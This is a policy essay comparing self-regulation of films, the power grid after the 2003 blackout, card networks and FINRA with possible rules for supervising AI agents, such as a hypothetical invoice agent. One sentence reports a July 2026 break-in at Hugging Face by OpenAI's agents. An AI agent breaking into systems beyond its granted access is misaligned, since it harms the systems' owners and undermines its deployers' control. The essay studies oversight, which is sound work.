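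The end of a code can also be good for the public. The Production Code kept gay characters and interracial couples off the screen for decades, and its power to exclude films from the market made those bans more effective. The Comics Code's drug rule denied the seal to a story that warned readers about drugs. The television case is more mixed. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (3)* (1982) reported that the NAB's president, Edward Fritts, thought the public lost out from the ruling. Viewers who disliked commercials might have agreed, but advertisers gained more freedom to buy the kind of commercials they wanted.

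An industry that can exclude products from the market can also use that power against its rivals. *Investigation of concentration of economic power* pointed out that the PCA could make its seal conditional on small cuts that destroyed a film's appeal. The monograph acknowledged that independent producers had made few complaints, but still questioned whether "an interested industry group" should have such control over its competitors. The same question would arise if a company that sells AI agents could decide which other agents were safe enough to sell.

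### Who could shut out an unsupervised AI agent?

Suppose supervising the invoice agent costs the manufacturer $60,000 a year, and its AI model provider threatens to cut off access if the agent is unsupervised. Suppose also that the provider would certainly notice a violation. If changing to an equally good provider with no such rule costs $10,000, the manufacturer will switch. But if every provider has the same rule, and doing the work without an agent would cost an extra $200,000 a year, the manufacturer is better off supervising. These figures are made up.

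That assumption was reasonable for films. The PCA could watch the whole film before release, and a theater could look for the seal. But a deployer has to keep supervising an agent after it is in use. A seal awarded in January would not show whether the clerk was still reading the payments in June. A business that controls access to the market for agents therefore also needs a way to see how deployers use them.

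Model providers are probably the closest equivalent to the studio theaters. Many agents send each request to a model on the provider's computers, so the provider can refuse service immediately. It might also see whether the agent stops to ask for approval before changing a supplier's bank details, but it can't easily tell whether the person who approves the change has checked it. A provider loses revenue whenever it cuts off a customer, so it will be reluctant to act unless its competitors do the same. An agreement among providers could raise antitrust problems, as the NAB's code did.

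Cloud hosts could refuse to run agents that lack an off switch or an activity log. They would reach some deployers that model providers miss, including those that run a model themselves on rented computers. But a cloud host usually knows even less than a model provider about how a customer's staff approve payments. Its most severe penalty, shutting down the customer's account, might also stop unrelated services.

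App stores resemble the comics distributors. They could reject a shopping agent that spends a person's money without asking, and they can test for a missing approval screen before listing the app. They have much less power over the invoice agent, which the manufacturer may install on its own systems without going through a store.

An insurer could require supervision as a condition of covering losses that an agent causes. It would have its own money at stake, and it could ask for records before it issued a policy or paid a claim. However, the manufacturer could go without insurance, so this would exclude violators only when a customer, a lender or the law required coverage.

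Large buyers may be the easiest place to start. A carmaker could refuse to buy parts from the manufacturer unless a named person approved every change to payment details, and it could demand the right to inspect the records. It wouldn't need other carmakers to agree. If it accounted for half the manufacturer's sales, the threat would be very effective. But the carmaker has no leverage over firms that sell it nothing, and its priorities may not match the public's. It would probably care more about its confidential designs than about the bank details of the manufacturer's other suppliers.

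Open-weight models limit what model providers can do. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so others can download it and run it on their own computers. The developer has no service to cut off and no practical way to take back every copy. It can attach license terms that require supervision, but to enforce them it would have to discover violations and sue. A manufacturer that disliked a commercial provider's rules could move its invoice agent to an open-weight model, much as a comics publisher could sell a title without the Comics Code seal through specialist shops.

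However, the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, which many firms would rent from a cloud host, and someone has to maintain the system. Some firms would supervise their agents rather than switch. If open-weight models become cheaper to run or better at the job, more firms will switch, and commercial providers will have less reason to impose a rule that drives customers away.

Insurers and large buyers don't have this problem, because they deal with the deployer and can set the same terms whichever model it uses. But they are free to ignore how agents are supervised, and many deployers have no customer powerful enough to insist on supervision. A minimum supervision rule would probably need the force of law to reach those deployers too.

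## Giving standards the force of law, as with the electric grid after 2003

American electric utilities followed voluntary reliability standards for almost forty years before the law made them compulsory. For much of that time, people in the industry warned that voluntary standards were too weak. Congress acted only after a blackout on August 14, 2003, cut off power to about 50 million people.

### A council without penalties

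An earlier blackout, on November 9, 1965, hit 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. Congress considered a bill on grid reliability in 1967 but did not pass it. In June 1968 the utilities set up the National Electric Reliability Council, the forerunner of today's NERC, according to NERC's *Milestones*. The council had no power to fine anyone. Two FERC lawyers, First and Faugust (2025), explain in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* that compliance relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest.

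Utilities had some reason to comply because they share a network, and a company that neglected its equipment could black out its own customers. But it could also black out people hundreds of miles away, and it would suffer little from those outages itself. Chemical companies similarly had less reason to keep their industry's pledges when their toxic emissions mostly harmed other people.

After a blackout in New York City in 1977, Congress let the federal government propose reliability standards, but those standards would have been voluntary too, and the government never proposed any. In 1992 NERC's own board declared that compliance should be mandatory. Then regulators opened the industry to competition, which gave utilities more reason to cut costs and less reason to help their neighbors. Two expert panels, one convened by the Department of Energy and the other by NERC, concluded in 1997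 that the rules had to be enforceable and that making them enforceable would take an act of Congress.

NERC reorganized itself on the model of the SROs under the SEC. By February 1999 its board had approved draft legislation supported by utilities, power producers and large electricity customers. First and Faugust report that members of Congress put the draft into several bills on restructuring the industry, but none passed. The main disputes had been over regional arrangements and the balance between state and federal authority.

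### The afternoon of August 14, 2003

The blackout began in northern Ohio, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The day was hot, but demand was below previous peaks. A power plant near Cleveland shut down at 1:31 p.m., which forced FirstEnergy to bring in more power from elsewhere. At 3:05 p.m., the system could still have survived the loss of any one line or plant.

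By then FirstEnergy's operators had lost their alarms. The software that warned them about failing equipment had stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m., and nothing alerted them to this. The main server failed at 2:41 p.m. The stalled program then moved to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. The computers paged the technical staff, who restarted the main server and believed they had fixed the problem. They did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working, and the operators assumed that no alarms meant no problems. A clerk who supervises an invoice agent could make the same mistake, because a broken approval queue can look the same as one with no risky payments to review.

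The regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO (MISO), should have provided a second check. But one of its analysts had switched off the automatic trigger for its monitoring software while he fixed a data problem. He forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. Someone noticed at about 2:40 p.m., but another data error kept the software from working properly until 4:04 p.m.

Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines shut off after touching trees that had grown too tall. Power lines sag when they heat up, but the first of the three was carrying only 44 percent of its rated load. Each time a line shut off, its power moved to the remaining lines, including smaller ones that could not carry it. Sixteen of the smaller lines eventually failed.

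A neighboring utility, American Electric Power, called FirstEnergy's control room at 2:32 p.m. about a line that had briefly disconnected, and again at 3:19 p.m. The operators had seen no alarm, so they assumed there was no problem. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant called three times about strange voltages, the last time to warn that the plant was close to shutting down. No one in the control room told the technical staff that the computers seemed to have failed until 3:42 p.m.

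The operators could still have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off some customers. The task force calculated that dropping 1,500 megawatts in the Cleveland-Akron area, roughly 22 percent of demand there, would have been enough. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for this, and its operators didn't do it by hand because they didn't understand how serious the situation was.

Just before 4:06 p.m., another major line, Sammis-Star, shut off after its protective equipment responded to the heavy load as if it were a short circuit. Similar equipment on other lines did the same, and the failure spread too fast for anyone to intervene. By 4:13 p.m., more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The blackout covered parts of eight states and Ontario, and some Americans had no power for four days. Estimates of the cost to the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

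### Broken rules and missing rules

NERC's president, Michehl Gent, said in ENR's *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why* that either somebody had broken the rules or the industry didn't have the right ones, and both turned out to be true.

NERC identified seven violations of its standards. Four were FirstEnergy's:

- It did not return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line.
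- It did not warn neighboring systems about the emergency.
- It did not use its analysis software to check what would happen if it lost more equipment.
- Its monitoring equipment did not alert operators to important changes.

MISO committed two violations. It failed to warn other coordinators, and it used out-of-date data to monitor the grid in real time. MISO and PJM, the neighboring coordinator, jointly committed the last violation by having no agreed procedure for problems near their shared boundary. But the standard on such procedures was so vague that the investigators couldn't identify exactly how the two had violated it. An examiner would have found it even harder to impose a fine.

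NERC had no standard for how far trees had to be from power lines, so none of the seven violations was specifically about trees. FirstEnergy managed its vegetation on a five-year cycle, which was normal for the industry. NERC's policies also had no detailed requirements for testing critical monitoring software.

These gaps make it harder to tell whether legal penalties would have prevented the blackout. The task force believed that if companies had followed the existing requirements, the disturbance either would not have become a blackout or would have stayed within FirstEnergy's area. This may be right, but the threat of a fine does not help an operator who doesn't know a line is down. Penalties would have had to give FirstEnergy's managers a reason to buy better monitoring tools and train their staff months earlier. Penalties would have done this more reliably if the standards had specified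 what the tools had to do.

Ontario's experience shows another limit. NERC's standards had been mandatory there since May 2002, but much of the province still lost power because of failures in Ohio, where the standards were voluntary. Supervision of agents could have the same problem if, for example, a well-supervised agent in one country relies on payment details from an unsupervised agent in another.

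The task force made 46 recommendations and said the most important was for Congress to make reliability standards mandatory and enforceable. The others included funding for NERC that did not depend on the companies it oversaw, enforceable standards for clearing trees, better training, and an independent source of data on reliability. The task force also recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they cut off customers under approved guidelines. A clerk who can stop an invoice agent may need similar protection, since she will sometimes delay payments that turn out to be fine.

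### How the standards became law

The Energy Policy Act, which became law on August 8, 2005, added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Most of the section came almost word for word from text that NERC and its allies had agreed on in the 1990s. The section authorized FERC to certify a single organization to write and enforce reliability standards, subject to FERC's oversight.

NERC had already started to prepare. In November 2004 it turned its operating policies and planning standards into 90 measurable standards, known as "Version 0". Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 2* also describes the older policies and standards as the basis for the first standards after the blackout. Version 0 took effect in April 2005, four months before the act, but compliance was still voluntary.

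In April 2006 NERC applied to become the certified organization and sent 102 standards to FERC, which certified it that July. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 standards in its Order No. 693. It ordered NERC to improve 56 of these, but companies had to follow them in the meantime. Enforcement began on June 18, 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day, according to NERC.

Enforcement began 22 months after the act, even though the industry already had a council and decades of written guidance. A new body for AI agents would probably need longer if it had to write its first standards from scratch.

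### Taking one standard apart

NERC now has a standard, FAC-003, meant to stop trees and other vegetation from causing outages on major transmission lines. An examiner can't easily check whether a company has pursued that aim hard enough, so the standard breaks it into specific requirements. The table shows the parts of the requirement on inspections next to an invented rule for the manufacturer's invoice agent.

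| Part | Inspecting power lines for trees | Invented rule for an invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: who must do what, and when | The owner inspects all its covered lines at least once per calendar year, with no more than 18 months between inspections | A named employee approves every payment to a new bank account before the money moves |
| Measure: what the company must be able to show | It inspected all the lines on time | An employee approved each of these payments in advance |
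| Evidence: examples of acceptable proof | Dated work orders, invoices or inspection records | Time-stamped approvals that match the bank's records |
| Violation risk factor: how much harm a violation could do | Medium | High |
| Violation severity level: how far the company fell short | From lower (missed 5 percent of lines or less) to severe (missed more than 15 percent) | From lower (1 percent of payments lacked approval) to severe (more than 5 percent) |

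If a utility inspects 920 of its 1,000 miles of covered lines, it has missed 8 percent, which is a moderate violation. Two examiners who look at the same records should reach the same answer without having to judge the utility's commitment to managing trees. The standard rates risk and severity separately because a company can neglect a minor duty completely or fall slightly short on an important one.

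However, a company can meet a checkable requirement without achieving the requirement's purpose. FirstEnergy flew over its transmission lines twice a year before the blackout, so it might well have passed an annual inspection requirement. The task force concluded that inspectors could not judge the distance between a tree and the line above it from the air. FAC-003 therefore also requires owners to keep vegetation at least a minimum distance from the line, so a company that has done all its inspections still violates the standard if a tree grows too close.

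The hypothetical rule for invoice agents has the same gap, because the employee could approve every payment on time without reading any of them. A second requirement could cover the result, for example by prohibiting payments to accounts the supplier had not confirmed. Results are harder to specify for agents that do more varied work. The safe distance between a tree and a power line can be calculated from physics, but no formula exists for how carefully someone should review an agent's draft contract.

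### Has the grid become more reliable?

In the two decades after 2003, no North American blackout cut off as many people as that year's did. This is limited evidence that making the standards law helped, because such blackouts were already rare. The ones in 1965 and 2003 were 38 years apart. If blackouts of that size happened at random about once every 38 years, there would be nearly a 60 percent chance of going 20 years without one even if nothing had improved.

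Smaller failures continued under the mandatory standards. In September 2011 a blackout spread across southern California, Arizona and part of Mexico in 11 minutes and cut off about 2.7 million customers. Staff from FERC and NERC found that operators had again been unable to see conditions clearly beyond their own systems. In February 2021 freezing weather shut down power plants and gas supplies in Texas, and grid operators had to cut off more than 4.5 million homes and businesses to prevent a total collapse. FERC and NERC staff had recommended better winter preparation after a similar freeze ten years earlier, but their advice on protecting power plants from the cold had not yet become a mandatory standard.

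Mandatory standards probably deserve some of the credit for any improvement, since they gave utilities a financial reason to trim trees and train operators. But much else changed at the same time. In February 2004, more than three years before it could fine anyone, NERC directed FirstEnergy, MISO and PJM to correct the failures behind the blackout by the end of June. MISO finished its monitoring software soon after the blackout, and FirstEnergy had decided to replace its control system well before it. The blackout also embarrassed the companies involved, which might have made them more careful for years even without a new law.

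These effects are hard to separate because the standards became enforceable across the continental United States on the same day. Researchers could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care, but no comparable group of American utilities stayed under the voluntary system.

### Which of these conditions did AI agents meet by late 2026?

It took more than a disaster to make the grid's standards binding. The 1965 blackout affected 30 million people but led only to a voluntary council. After the 2003 blackout, investigators could point to written standards that companies had broken, a council already existed to enforce them, and much of the industry supported a bill that was ready to pass.

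AI agents met the first condition for reform, a known weakness. Research on agents had described how human review can fail, and the companies that signed the White House Accord had accepted that it might make sense to turn its steps into law. The closest thing to a disaster was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which did far less damage than either blackout. The Accord that followed in September was voluntary, so the response looks more like the voluntary standards adopted after the 1965 blackout than the law passed after the 2003 one.

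The other conditions were mostly missing. The FINRA-style body was still a proposal, and there was no agreed text on agent supervision that an industry coalition could ask Congress to pass. The existing guidance was much less specific than NERC's. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, covers human oversight in general terms and only for high-risk systems. The minimum standards due under the Accord in January 2027 would apply only to the companies that signed it, not to a manufacturer that uses an agent to pay invoices.

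Of these gaps, the lack of written standards is the easiest to fill without waiting for a disaster. Version 0 existed before Congress acted, so companies could have found out which parts were unclear before anyone could fine them for a mistake. A similar draft for AI agents would give legislators standards they could later make binding.

A draft can also gain some force before then. After two major blackouts in the western United States in 1996, some utilities there signed contracts agreeing to pay fines if they broke certain reliability standards. They did this seven years before the Ohio blackout, and the contracts required no new law.

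## Enforcing by contract, as card networks do

Payment card networks also enforce their rules through contracts, on a much larger scale than the western utilities did. A shop that lets criminals steal card numbers can end up paying Visa millions of dollars, even if it broke no law and never signed a contract with Visa.

### How a penalty reaches a shop

Visa's rules bind banks and other financial institutions, including the bank that handles a shop's card payments, called the acquirer. The acquirer passes the rules to the shop by contract, so Visa tells shops to check that contract for additional requirements. If a shop breaks the security rules, Visa charges the acquirer, and the acquirer charges the shop.

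A bank outside the network can't process Visa payments, and a shop without an acquirer can't take cards. Changing acquirers doesn't help the shop much, because Visa's rules bind every acquirer. If the shop goes bankrupt, its acquirer may have to absorb the penalty, so the acquirer has a reason to check on its shops beforehand.

Criminals broke into the card systems of the American shoe retailer Genesco in December 2009 and remained there for a year. Visa fined Genesco's two acquirers, Wells Fargo and Fifth Third, $5,000 each and charged them another $13.3 million in assessments. Dissent (2013) reported in *Genesco takes VISA to court over data breach (updated)* that the banks paid, took the money from Genesco's accounts, and left Genesco to try to recover it. The banks could do this because Genesco had agreed to indemnify them (Out-Law News, 2013).

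The fines made up less than 0.1 percent of the total. eWeek reported that the assessments were for counterfeit fraud and operating expenses. Charges like these make a shop pay for harm that would otherwise fall on the banks that issued the cards, which a voluntary pledge can't do. But a careless shop that happens to avoid a breach may pay very little.

Genesco sued Visa in March 2013, and Visa held the money during the dispute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Genesco Wins One, Loses One* (2013) recounts that Genesco claimed to have complied with the security standard throughout, while Visa called the breach one of the largest in its system's history. Digital Transactions reported that Genesco also argued the hackers would not have got any card data in its log files, because its servers rebooted regularly and overwrote them.

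Genesco also argued that Visa's own documents treated the fines as punishment rather than compensation, which would make them unenforceable under California law, according to Dissent's *Visa’s fines are punitive, not compensatory* (2013). American courts are generally reluctant to enforce contract terms that punish someone out of proportion to the harm. If a clerk approved 200 of an agent's payments without reading them and none caused any harm, a large contractual penalty might not survive in court, whereas a supervised SRO can fine a firm before anyone has lost money.

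### The card industry's security standard

The standard in the Genesco case was the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the major card networks founded in 2006, writes the standard, and the networks and acquirers enforce it. Assessors and participating companies can comment on drafts, as they did for the current version, 4.0.1, according to the Council's *Just Published*.

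Every merchant that takes cards has to follow the standard, but how it proves this depends mainly on its size. In Visa's system, a merchant with more than 6 million Visa transactions a year needs a formal annual assessment, usually by an outside assessor. Most smaller merchants fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. Visa has separate tiers for merchants with 1 million to 6 million transactions and for online shops with 20,000 to 1 million, and it can move a merchant up a tier after a breach. This keeps costs down for small merchants, but nobody independent checks most merchants. Even outside assessors are usually hired by the merchant and may not want to lose a client.

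The council published version 4.0 in March 2022 with 64 new requirements. It gave companies until March 31, 2025, to meet 51 of them, as the PCI Security Standards Council's *Coffee with the Council Podcast* explains. Some were fairly ordinary, such as longer passwords. Two responded to a newer kind of theft, in which criminals plant code on a shop's website to copy card numbers as customers type them. Under requirement 6.4.3, a shop must keep a list of the scripts on its payment page and authorize each one. Under requirement 11.6.1, it must check the page regularly for unauthorized changes. An examiner can test whether a shop has done both, just as one can test whether a utility has inspected its power lines.

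### Compliance and breaches

Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, has published compliance rates for years. The rates come from interim assessments, done between the annual ones, so they give some idea of whether companies keep up their security when no certificate is due. The share of companies that passed rose from 11.1 percent in the 2014 report to 20 percent in the 2015 report, according to Digital Transactions. It then reached 48.4 percent in 2015 and 55.4 percent in 2016, as Information Security Buzz reported. It fell for the next three years, to 27.9 percent in 2019, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*.

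These figures cover only the companies that Verizon assessed, so shifts in its mix of clients could explain some of the changes. A company that misses one requirement also counts the same as one that misses dozens. Still, it's striking that most of the assessed companies failed in 2019, when the standard was about 15 years old and had money behind it.

Companies that had passed an assessment have also suffered large breaches. Target was certified in September 2013, according to its chief executive, and about two months later criminals began stealing some 40 million card numbers from its stores. Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor, passed an assessment in 2008, the same year it was breached. Visa later removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies.

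Verizon reported in 2017 that none of the breached companies it had investigated was fully compliant with the standard at the time of the breach. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it sounds, because investigators search a breached company much more thoroughly than an assessor would and can usually find something wrong. About half of all the companies Verizon assessed were also not fully compliant, so finding a violation at a breached company doesn't show that it caused the breach.

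A better test would compare breach rates at merchants that had passed with those at similar merchants that had failed. The networks are well placed to do this, but they don't publish the merchant-level data that outsiders would need. They also don't regularly publish how many merchants they penalize or how much those merchants pay. Visa does release some other totals, such as the 106 million payment disputes it processed in 2025 (Maruccia, 2026, *Visa processed 106 million disputes last year*). Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care because the government made chemical plants report their emissions, but card security has no comparable public record.

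### Purchases by AI agents

Card networks have traditionally assumed in their rules that a person is involved in a purchase. For example, a merchant can charge a stored card for a monthly subscription only after the customer has made an initial payment. An agent, however, may pick a shop its customer has never used. If the shop treats the purchase as the customer's own, the network may expect the customer to take part at checkout, and the agent can't do this for her. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes this problem and reports that by April 2026 Visa's public rulebook had express provisions for agents, while Mastercard's public processing rules did not.

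Visa now requires agent payment platforms to register with it, authenticate the customer's instructions, enforce the customer's limits and keep records, according to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. Mastercard issues Agentic Tokens, which stand in for a card number, and maintains *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, a draft specification for consent records. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have a protocol for purchases inside ChatGPT. *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (tianpan.co, 2026) compares that protocol with the card networks' schemes.

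| Scheme | Agent's identity | Record of consent | Limits | Who bears the loss from a wrong purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | Visa vets the agent and gives it a digital signing key | The platform authenticates and stores the customer's instruction | The platform enforces the limits the customer set | Existing card rules apply |
| Mastercard | A token ties the card to one agent | A tamper-evident record of what the customer allowed (draft) | The token works only for certain shops and under the customer's consent policy | Mastercard treats this as an open question |
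| Google (AP2) | The customer's signed instructions name the agent's key | The customer signs the final order, or signs limits in advance | Any constraint that software can check, such as a maximum price | AP2 does not decide |
| OpenAI and Stripe | OpenAI's platform presents a token from Stripe | The token reflects the payment the customer authorized | The token works only for that payment | The shop remains the seller, so it would usually face the dispute |

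The methods for identifying agents are quite well developed. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how a shop checks an agent's signature to confirm that an approved agent sent the request and that nobody altered it. Visa could presumably exclude an agent that misbehaved by withdrawing its approval. However, a valid signature doesn't show that the agent is buying what the customer wanted.

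The schemes are also still new. In November 2026 Visa extended its testing program to merchants and acquirers, with more than 140 participants.

### Following one purchase through AP2

Suppose an employee at the manufacturer asks a shopping agent to buy four toner cartridges of a particular model for no more than $300. She doesn't want to approve the final order herself. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* would handle the purchase as follows:

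1. The agent drafts two "open mandates", one for the order and one for the payment, which contain her limits. A separate screen shows them to her, and she signs. This screen must run on ordinary code rather than a language model, so the agent can't talk it into anything.
2. The agent finds the cartridges for $280. The shop sends it a signed copy of the order, and the agent signs "closed mandates" for that exact order. Her open mandates name the agent's key, so another agent can't use them.
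3. The company that holds her card details checks the payment against her limits. If it passes, this company gives the agent a payment credential.
4. The shop checks that the order matches the one it sent and stays within her limits, and its payment processor checks that the credential is for this order.
5. The agent receives signed receipts for the order and the payment. If anyone disputes the purchase, these and the mandates are evidence of what each party saw.

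If the agent had tried to spend $320, the check in step 3 should have rejected the payment. The agent couldn't have got around this by persuading the shop's chatbot, because the checks must also run in ordinary code. AP2 recommends that the mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which limits how long an agent can keep buying things by mistake.

AP2 also has a mode in which the employee sees and signs the final order. Here she supervises the agent by approving each action, whereas in the other mode she limits its permissions. But her signature doesn't prove that she read the order.

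### Who pays for a wrong purchase?

An agent can follow its instructions and still buy something useless. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* gives the example of a flight that meets all of a traveler's criteria but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch a connection. The traveler could argue that she obviously wanted enough time to make the connection, but a consent record would show that she never said so.

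US law presumes that a consumer who gives an agent her debit card details authorized its payments, even ones she didn't intend. With a credit card, she can dispute charges for goods that she didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed, and Mondaq expects the shop to bear the loss in practice. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* says that the card networks have not yet shifted liability for agent purchases. The issuing bank generally bears the risk of fraud, which doesn't include a bad choice by a properly authorized agent.

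American Express has made the most generous promise so far. It says it will in the future protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error, if the agent is registered and sent it the customer's authenticated instructions. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the customer must first try to return the goods where possible, and that American Express may reject claims that depend on subjective words like "best". The framework for recording those instructions came out on October 13, 2026, with no live integrations at the time. If the promise takes effect, it will give agent companies a reason to keep good records without anyone having to fine them.

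### How far could card contracts reach?

Card networks can change their rules without waiting for a legislature, and their contracts reach small shops in many countries. Visa had rules for agents while Congress was still considering bills. For card purchases, contracts may therefore set a minimum level of human supervision sooner than an SRO would.

They do little about the manufacturer's invoice agent, which pays suppliers by bank transfer. Under the state laws that cover business transfers, an unauthorized payment generally still binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. The manufacturer therefore has good reason to supervise the agent, but no card network requires it to. This may change, since Visa and Mastercard are competing to set the rules for business payments by agents, according to PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use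 B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce*.

The networks' own interests are a more lasting limitation. They want less fraud, but they also earn money from transactions, and an extra approval step can lose a sale. They have even less reason to care about harm that doesn't involve a disputed payment. If the invoice agent sent one supplier's bank details to another while paying by card, the payment could still satisfy every limit in the mandate.

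An agent that edits code or files has no natural equivalent of the card network, because it doesn't need a bank or a shop to accept its work. It can delete a database with the permissions its deployer has already given it. A company that hosts code could refuse any change that a person hasn't signed, but the customer usually controls that setting, and the agent may also be able to edit files on the customer's own computers. Losses are also harder to charge to anyone. Visa can estimate the fraud that followed a breach and bill the acquirer. A bug that an agent introduced may not cause trouble for months, and by then several people may have changed the same code.

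The signed mandate could still be useful for these agents. A person could sign a list of the files an agent may change, and ordinary software could block everything else. The deployer could set this up today, but Visa has no reason to require it.

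## Dividing power between industry, independent directors and government

Card networks write rules that suit their own business, and the members of a self-regulatory organization would like to do the same. Their ability to do so depends on who sits on the board, who nominates its directors, who funds the organization, who approves the rules, and who can write a rule if the organization won't.

Suppose an SRO for AI agents is considering a rule that a named employee must approve every payment to a new bank account. Its members might prefer a vaguer rule that would cost them almost nothing.

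### Board seats and money

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas. A public governor can't have a material business relationship with a member firm.

The public governors can outvote the industry if they are united. But if all 10 industry governors vote the same way, they need only two public governors to reach 12 of the 22 votes. If the industry governors split evenly, each side needs seven public governors. An independent majority therefore protects the public best when the industry governors disagree. AI developers might well disagree about which tests a model should pass, since each company's models have different weaknesses, but they are more likely to agree that supervision should cost little.

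For an AI body, Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors, so no company would have a guaranteed seat. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates for the independent seats. Each candidate would need separate majorities of the industry governors and the sitting independent governors, and the supervising agency could veto anyone they chose. This should keep out people who merely do what the industry wants, as well as people whom nobody in the industry respects.

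However, the industry could also gain by rejecting every candidate for the independent seats. On a board of 12 independent and 10 industry governors, five industry governors are enough to block a candidate. If three independent seats became vacant and the industry governors kept refusing to fill them, the industry would have a majority of 10 to 9. The law could prevent this by letting departing governors stay until the board approves their successors.

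The first board needs a different procedure because it has no sitting governors to vote. Thomas suggests that the statute either name the first independent governors or set up a selection committee with members from industry, the supervising agency, civil society and politics.

FINRA's member firms can't legally refuse to pay its fees, but they can press for a smaller budget. Thomas would instead charge companies that provide computing power for AI, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The statute would set a minimum and maximum charge as a percentage of spending on computing. He estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, so a staff of 100 would cost about $100 million. If customers spent $100 billion a year on computing, a charge of 0.1 percent would cover this. The body would then depend less on any one developer, but Google and Microsoft would still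 have some influence because they both sell computing power and develop AI models.

### Who can write a rule the industry doesn't want?

The SEC and FERC have different powers when the organizations they supervise fail to propose a good rule. The SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules. If FINRA refused to require approval of payments to new accounts, the SEC could add that requirement to FINRA's rules after public notice and comment. FERC can order a standard from NERC or send one back, but it can't write one itself.

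FERC's method can still work quickly. In April 2013 someone shot at transformers in a California substation and badly damaged them. In March 2014 FERC ordered NERC to propose a physical security standard within 90 days. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November. But the utilities had just seen what an attack could do, so they had good reason to cooperate.

An industry that doesn't want a rule could delay it by proposing a series of weak ones. If each draft took nine months to write and three months to review, three weak drafts would take three years. Thomas argues that FERC can't impose consequences for an inadequate response. This is probably a bit too strong, since the statute lets FERC act against NERC to enforce an order. But FERC would find it hard to punish NERC for a weak standard that still answers the order.

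Congress strengthened the SEC's power over SRO rules in stages. The Maloney Act of 1938 let brokers form associations and register them with the SEC, and FINRA's predecessor registered in 1939. The SEC could block the association's rule changes and strike down its existing rules, but it could rewrite rules only on certain organizational matters, such as how the association chose its directors. In 1975 Congress required SEC approval before most rule changes took effect and let the SEC amend an SRO's rules on any subject within the purposes of the securities law.

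Those purposes still limit the SEC. In 1990 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule that barred exchanges from listing companies that reduced their existing shareholders' voting rights. The court held that the SEC had gone beyond the purposes of the securities law and into corporate governance, which states traditionally regulate. Similarly, if an AI statute gave an agency power only over the safety of AI models, a court might not let the agency decide how a manufacturer supervises its invoice agent.

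The SEC can also weaken a rulebook, because it can delete rules as well as add them, but FERC can't delete a NERC standard by itself. This difference matters more now that, as Thomas notes, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. An administration that disliked a supervision rule could appoint people who would delete it.

Thomas proposes a compromise in which the agency could ask the SRO for a rule on a topic by a statutory deadline, and write its own if the SRO failed to respond adequately. The law would limit the topics, and the agency would have to give reasons, take public comments and defend its rule against any court challenge. The SRO would have a good reason to write a decent rule itself, since its members would probably like the agency's version less.

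This compromise doesn't help much if the agency wants no rule at all. Under Thomas's design, the agency must approve every SRO rule, partly for constitutional reasons. A hostile agency can therefore block new rules, even if an independent board can resist political pressure to rewrite its existing ones.

### From a FINRA for AI to an industry body

Thomas proposed a supervised SRO for AI in April 2026. In June, Google published its own framework, which uses FINRA's structure and calls the new body a FARO. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, followed with an essay in July.

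Kahn (2026) explains in *A FINRA for AI?* that Hassabis wanted the leading AI companies to pay for the body. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the US could require them for every frontier model distributed there. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, replied that the plan needed independent audits and a clear and precise route from voluntary to mandatory rules.

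The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reportedly helped develop a plan for a similar body under the SEC. Kahn describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to oversee SROs, but FERC has such authority over NERC. Thomas objects that the SEC lacks the expertise to test models for cyber and biological threats. He would build the supervising agency from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests models. The SEC's lack of testing expertise would matter less for a body that supervised agents in use, because checking whether a manufacturer follows its approval procedures is fairly similar to checking whether a brokerage does.

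The federal plans then stalled. The White House had drafted an executive order on a public-private body, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026). The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. Zuckerberg believes each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

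OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been meeting since July. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported federal requirements but thought the main AI companies had to set up a standards body even without the government's support, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that the companies were working on such a body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported.

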